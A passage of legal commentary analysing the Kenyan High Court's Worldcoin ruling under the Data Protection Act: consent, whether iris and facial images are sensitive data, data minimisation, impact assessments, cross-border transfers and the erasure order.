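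CIPIT recommends that companies use a consent checklist and keep records of when, how and for what purpose each person consented. These records would help a company meet its burden of proof. But a record that someone pressed "accept" at 2.15 p.m. doesn't show who pressed it, and a checklist that an operator fills in has the same weakness.

CIPIT also calls for digital literacy training, so that people understand their rights and can resist pressure. Training might lead more people to ask what happens to their scans, but it would not have helped them much with the consent form, which gave no one, however well informed, a way to accept the identity check and refuse the staff training. The law already puts the duty to explain on the company, and CIPIT's earlier commentary notes that the Commissioner had issued guidance on consent in 2021, the year the scanning began.

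In an enforcement notice, which the judge summarised in the 2024 case, the Commissioner told the companies to simplify their consent process, make sure people gave informed consent before choosing data custody, and stop operators from using people's phones. The last instruction would have given the companies' records some value as proof of consent. The judge's summary does not mention the operators' commissions.

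## Was the data sensitive, was it all needed, and could it leave Kenya?

According to the High Court of Kenya, Tools for Humanity told the Commissioner in June 2023 that the facial images the Orb recorded were not sensitive data. If that was right, the company could have handled them under the ordinary rules for personal data, without the extra limits on using sensitive data and sending it abroad.

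Section 2 of the Act defines biometric data as "personal data resulting from specific technical processing based on physical, physiological or behavioural characterisation", and gives fingerprinting, DNA analysis, blood typing, voice recognition, earlobe geometry and retinal scanning as examples. It doesn't mention iris scanning, which is different from retinal scanning because the retina is the layer at the back of the eye and the iris is the coloured ring around the pupil. The omission probably doesn't matter, because the word "including" before the examples suggests the list isn't exhaustive, and an iris code fits the general words well, since software produces it by measuring a physical feature.

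The company's argument about faces relies on the same words. Arguably, no "specific technical processing" of a photograph happens until software measures the face in it. Similarly, under recital 51 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify the person. But the same argument would apply to the Orb's iris images, which are just as raw as photographs of faces, and the company does not seem to have extended it to them.

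It also conflicts with another part of section 2, which counts data "revealing" a person's race, sex, health status or ethnic social origin as sensitive, along with biometric data. MZIZI Africa's case note on the Commissioner's 2023 determination lists inferences about age range, skin colour and gender among the data the project collected. If the company drew these from the facial images, as seems likely, it can hardly argue that the images revealed nothing about race or sex. But relying on "revealing" makes almost any portrait sensitive, including a school photograph.

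Justice Aburili called iris and facial scans "biometric identifiers" in paragraph 173, without discussing the definition or the company's argument. The Commissioner's office has since included iris patterns and facial geometry in its definition of "biometric", in ODPC's *Guidance Notes on Biometric Data* (2025), issued that November. Guidance can't amend the Act, but the Commissioner could settle the point more firmly under section 47, which lets her prescribe further categories of sensitive data.

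### Can people consent to the use of their sensitive data?

Section 44 forbids the processing of sensitive data unless section 25, the list of general principles, "applies to that processing". Section 45 then sets out the permitted grounds:

- a non-profit body with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim is handling data about its members or regular contacts;
- the person has manifestly made the data public;
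- the processing is necessary for a legal claim, for the obligations or specific rights of the controller or the person, or to protect the vital interests of someone who cannot consent.

Consent is not on the list. In the GDPR's equivalent provision, explicit consent comes first.

If the Kenyan list is complete, a person's consent cannot make it lawful to collect her biometric data. Worldcoin's scans would then have been unlawful even if everyone had understood the form and nobody had received a token, so the argument about payment would have been unnecessary. Many ordinary practices would also be in doubt, such as bank customers choosing to log in with a fingerprint.

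The text doesn't require this result. Section 45 provides that a controller "may" process sensitive data on the listed grounds, whereas section 48, on transfers abroad, uses "only where". The prohibition is in section 44, which refers back to section 25's requirement that processing be lawful, and section 30 makes consent a lawful ground. Section 49 also requires consent before anyone processes sensitive data outside Kenya, which would be odd if consent were not a valid ground within Kenya. But on this reading, sensitive data would have more permitted grounds than ordinary data, when Parliament presumably wanted fewer.

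Tools for Humanity seems to have assumed something like the second reading, since it defended its legal basis by citing compliance with sections 25 and 44. The Commissioner relied on section 45 to reject the company's claim of legitimate interests. As far as the judgment shows, nobody asked whether section 45 also excluded consent, and the judge assessed the consent as though valid consent would have been enough.

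In its 2025 guidance, the ODPC tells controllers that they must satisfy both section 30 and one of the conditions in section 45. It says section 45 prevents them from relying on legitimate interests alone, but it accepts consent, which section 45 also omits. A company that relies on its customers' consent will therefore find no section 45 condition to go with it. Parliament could fix this by adding explicit consent to that section's conditions.

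### How much data did the check need?

Section 25(d) limits controllers to data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for their purpose. Under regulation 33 of the Government of Kenya's General Regulations, they should avoid personal data where they can achieve the purpose without it, and delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it. The law firm AB & David describes the related duty of data protection by design as achieving a goal in the least privacy-intrusive way possible.

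In its June 2023 letter, Tools for Humanity defended its processing as minimally intrusive and pointed to its use of zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Someone with a World ID can use one to show a website that they are a verified human without revealing who they are. This protects their privacy on websites after they have signed up, but it doesn't limit what the Orb photographs or what the company stores.

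The judgment doesn't record which less intrusive methods the Commissioner had in mind when she rejected the company's claim of legitimate interests, and they aren't obvious. An operator can see that someone is human, so the hard part is checking that she hasn't already signed up, perhaps in another country. Phone numbers wouldn't work because people can buy several. An identity card would work better within Kenya, but it would exclude people who don't have one and would give the company their names. Tools for Humanity therefore had a reasonable argument for comparing some physical feature. That argument supports using the iris code, but keeping the photographs only for the moments it takes to calculate the code and check that a living person is in front of the Orb.

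Training software on the photographs is harder to defend. Tools for Humanity told the Commissioner in May 2022 that the first phase of the project was a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase", so it disclosed that training was one of its aims. Training software to recognise irises requires pictures of irises, but checking whether someone has signed up before requires only their code and everyone else's. The two aims are connected, because software trained on too few African eyes might wrongly reject more African users. A company could deal with that risk by recruiting a sample of volunteers who knew what their pictures were for, instead of using the pictures of everyone who had agreed to store a backup.

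Techweez's opinion piece *Worldcoin autopsy* (2026) compares this kind of collection to the mining of African cobalt and manganese, with data as the raw material for models that foreign companies sell back. The comparison fits the training images better than the iris codes, which are at least of some use to the people they come from.

MZIZI Africa reports that, besides the photographs, the project collected email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, phone-book contacts, GPS locations, Wi-Fi access points and information from cell towers. Some of this may have served the wallet app, since access to contacts makes it easier for people to send tokens to friends. But very little of it helps to show that someone is unique, and collecting it is hard to reconcile with a claim of minimal intrusion.

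Hong Kong's privacy regulator, PCPD (2024), objected to Worldcoin's plan to keep personal data for up to ten years to train AI models for user verification. It also found the face and iris images unnecessary and excessive, and ordered the project to stop scanning. In the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong privacy watchdog calls for ChatGPT creator’s crypto project to halt*, a company spokesman complained that the regulator had overlooked its data minimisation and its deletion of iris codes. The deletion argument would not have helped the company in Kenya in 2023, when Worldcoin always kept the codes.

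Justice Aburili decided almost none of this. She did not rule on whether the companies had collected too much data, or evaluate the zero-knowledge proofs or the Commissioner's claim about less intrusive methods. Her judgment leaves open whether Kenyan law allows future operators to use iris scans to check that people are unique.

The 2025 guidance is more detailed, and requires controllers to show that biometric processing is necessary and proportionate and to collect as little biometric data as the purpose allows. In one example, a financial institution controls access to a server room with two fingerprints per person instead of ten, and stores templates that can't be turned back into images. By that standard an iris code might be acceptable, but an archive of eye photographs would be very hard to justify. When a service relies on consent to use biometric data, the ODPC also expects the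 controller to offer another means of access to people who withdraw it. An office with a fingerprint lock can easily do this, but it would be difficult for a service whose purpose is to ensure that each person has only one account.

### Who had filed an impact assessment?

Under section 31, a controller or processor must assess high-risk processing before it begins. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out safeguards. The controller or processor must submit the report 60 days before processing starts. Platinum De Plus argued, correctly, that the duty applies only in very specific instances, but regulation 49 lists biometric processing as one of them.

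Tools for Humanity filed its assessment in June 2022, more than a year after the first scans. Under Regulation 52(3), an assessment counts as approved if the Commissioner does not reply within 60 days. She replied within a week, questioning the company's legal basis and its consent for transfers, so the assessment was not automatically approved.

In her 2023 determination, the Commissioner accepted that Tools for Humanity had submitted an assessment. According to MZIZI Africa's summary, she objected that the Worldcoin Foundation took over while she was still reviewing it and kept collecting data without submitting its own. Section 31 supports her objection because it puts the duty on the controller or processor, and the foundation was a new controller.

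The foundation could have replied that it used the same Orbs and software, and that section 31(4) defines an assessment by the processing operations, not by who runs them. But the handover came at about the same time as the public launch and the token's introduction. Regulation 49 also covers changes that may increase the risk to people, and the move from a field test to queues of thousands was surely such a change.

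The High Court went further than the Commissioner. In paragraph 178, Justice Aburili held that "the respondents failed to conduct" an assessment, without distinguishing those who had filed one from those who had not. Read literally, this is wrong about Tools for Humanity. Its assessment appears in the Commissioner's own evidence, and the company said it had filed an update in September 2023. The Commissioner's lawyers had made the narrower argument that the companies had not produced an assessment her office considered adequate. The judge's orders are closer to that argument, since they refer to using an "inadequate" assessment.

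She didn't explain what was inadequate about the assessment, even though the companies had argued that the applicants could not point to any deficiency. The Commissioner's objections in 2022 were largely about the legal basis for the processing and the contracts between the companies, and less about the risks to the people scanned. Lateness would have been a simpler ground. Section 31 had been in force since November 2019, and an assessment made a year into the scanning can't satisfy a duty to assess first, however thorough it is. The applicants also cited *Republic v Joe Mucheru* (2021), in which, they said, the High Court had found that the government acted illegally by rolling out its Huduma identity cards without an assessment.

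### Sending the data abroad

A company can send ordinary personal data out of Kenya on any of several legal grounds. Section 25(h) allows a transfer on proof of adequate safeguards or with the person's consent. Section 48 allows one if the company has given the Commissioner proof of appropriate safeguards, or if the transfer is necessary for a purpose such as performing a contract with the person. Regulation 40 allows a transfer on the basis of safeguards, a decision by the Commissioner that the destination offers adequate protection, necessity, or consent.

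Section 49(1) permits sensitive data to be processed abroad only with both the person's consent and "confirmation of appropriate safeguards". Under regulation 46, consent to a transfer must be explicit and given after the person has learned of the possible risks.

Regulation 41 gives two ways to establish the safeguards. A legal instrument can bind the recipient to protection "essentially equivalent" to Kenya's, or the controller can assess the circumstances and conclude for itself that appropriate safeguards exist. Either way, the controller must record the date, the recipient, the reason and the data, and show the record to the Commissioner on request. Section 49 doesn't specify who gives the "confirmation". The Commissioner's lawyers argued that the companies had to justify their safeguards to her office. That is the more natural reading, because confirmation usually comes from someone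 else.

JURIST reports that the Commissioner found against the companies on both requirements, holding that they had transferred data on invalid consent and without the confirmation that section 49(1) requires. The companies had asked for permission to send data abroad in the same form they used for sign-ups. If that consent was not free or specific, it could not authorise the transfer, however good the security in Germany was. The dispute over whether facial images were sensitive mattered because data that was not sensitive could have left Kenya under section 48 without consent.

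On safeguards, the applicants argued in Katiba Institute's court papers that the transfers breached regulation 41(1). Amit Gadhia, writing for IAPP, pointed out that the Commissioner had not approved any standard contract clauses for companies to use. He read "essentially equivalent" as requiring "zero risk" in the transfer, and doubted that Worldcoin's transfers to the United States could qualify, citing the Irish regulator's decision against Meta. But regulation 41 requires protection equivalent to Kenyan law, and Kenyan law does not remove all risk. The Act exempts processing that is necessary for national security, so American surveillance may conflict less with Kenya's rules than with Europe's. The consent form also listed Germany and the United Kingdom, where safeguards would have been easier to prove.

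Later evidence suggests that the actual safeguards were poor. The Bavaria Data Protection Authority (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text in a database from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024. The database probably included Kenyan codes, because the project had to compare codes from different countries to detect repeat sign-ups.

Justice Aburili dealt with transfers in two paragraphs. In paragraph 192 she wrote that section 48 prohibits sending personal data abroad unless the Commissioner has determined that the receiving country protects it adequately. The section contains no such rule, and it also lets a company rely on proof of safeguards or on necessity. Under regulation 40, a decision about the country is one of four bases for a transfer. If her summary were right, a Kenyan business could not store its customers' email addresses on a foreign server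 until the Commissioner had approved the country hosting it.

In paragraph 193 the judge found no evidence that the companies had complied. That would probably have decided the point under the correct test too, since the judgment records no proof of safeguards from them. She did not mention section 49, the stricter rule that governed the scans, or identify which data had gone where. CIPIT describes the ruling as one under sections 48 and 49 and regulation 46, which reflects the law more accurately than it reflects what she wrote. CIPIT also reports, from the parliamentary inquiry, that the companies stored data on Amazon servers in South Africa, a country the judge did not mention.

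The applicants also argued that Worldcoin's privacy policy left people without enforceable rights because it sent disputes to arbitration outside Kenya. The judge recorded this argument but did not rule on it. The clause could not have stopped the Commissioner from investigating, and it did not bind the five organisations that sued. But it could have seriously hindered anyone seeking compensation under section 65, because few people would arbitrate abroad over a single scan. A right that is too expensive to use is a weak safeguard, so the Commissioner could reasonably have counted the clause against the companies when deciding whether their safeguards were appropriate.

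Under the 2025 guidance, a company needs an impact assessment specific to the transfer and copies of its contracts with recipients. The ODPC also tells controllers to keep a complete, current copy of biometric data in a Kenyan data centre, citing section 50 and regulation 26. But regulation 26 mainly covers state interests and essential services, such as civil registration, elections, schools and health care. A private project like World ID doesn't obviously fall under it. An extra copy would also give thieves another target, and regulation 33 discourages unnecessary copies.

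### What did the companies erase?

The Sharp Daily reported the court's seven-day deadline for erasing the data and the Commissioner's confirmation, dated 20 January 2026, that it had been erased. The confirmation came more than eight months after the deadline, but the companies may have erased the data well before she announced it, so the gap doesn't prove they were late.

Justice Aburili did not explain how her erasure order fitted with the High Court of Kenya's January 2024 preservation order. The criminal inquiry was over by the time of her judgment, as The Standard's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* notes, so prosecutors no longer needed the evidence. Individuals might still have needed it, because anyone who now claims compensation will find it harder to prove that an Orb scanned them.

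CIO Africa's *Kenya confirms deletion of Worldcoin biometric data* reports that the notice covered all biometric information collected in Kenya, which should include the iris codes. They are the clearest example of data "resulting from specific technical processing", and the Bavaria Data Protection Authority treated them as personal data when it ordered the foundation to erase codes. A company might still argue that a code it has encrypted or split into pieces no longer identifies anyone. A Kenyan who signed up in 2023 could test the deletion by going to an Orb in another country. If the system recognised her as a repeat visitor, something derived from her iris would still exist.

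The court's order may not cover models trained on the images. It required the companies to destroy "personal biometric data" collected with the Orb, but a trained model is a set of numerical settings that may not contain any recoverable picture of an eye. Erasing a photograph does not undo the training, so if the companies used Kenyan images to improve their software, they could have kept the improvement without breaching the order. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Confirms Worldcoin Biometric Data Deleted* presents the erasure as reassurance that nobody can misuse or leak the identifiers, which is fair for the photographs if the companies erased every copy. Regulators elsewhere have explicitly ordered companies to delete models too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete both its users' pictures and the facial recognition models it had built from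 them.
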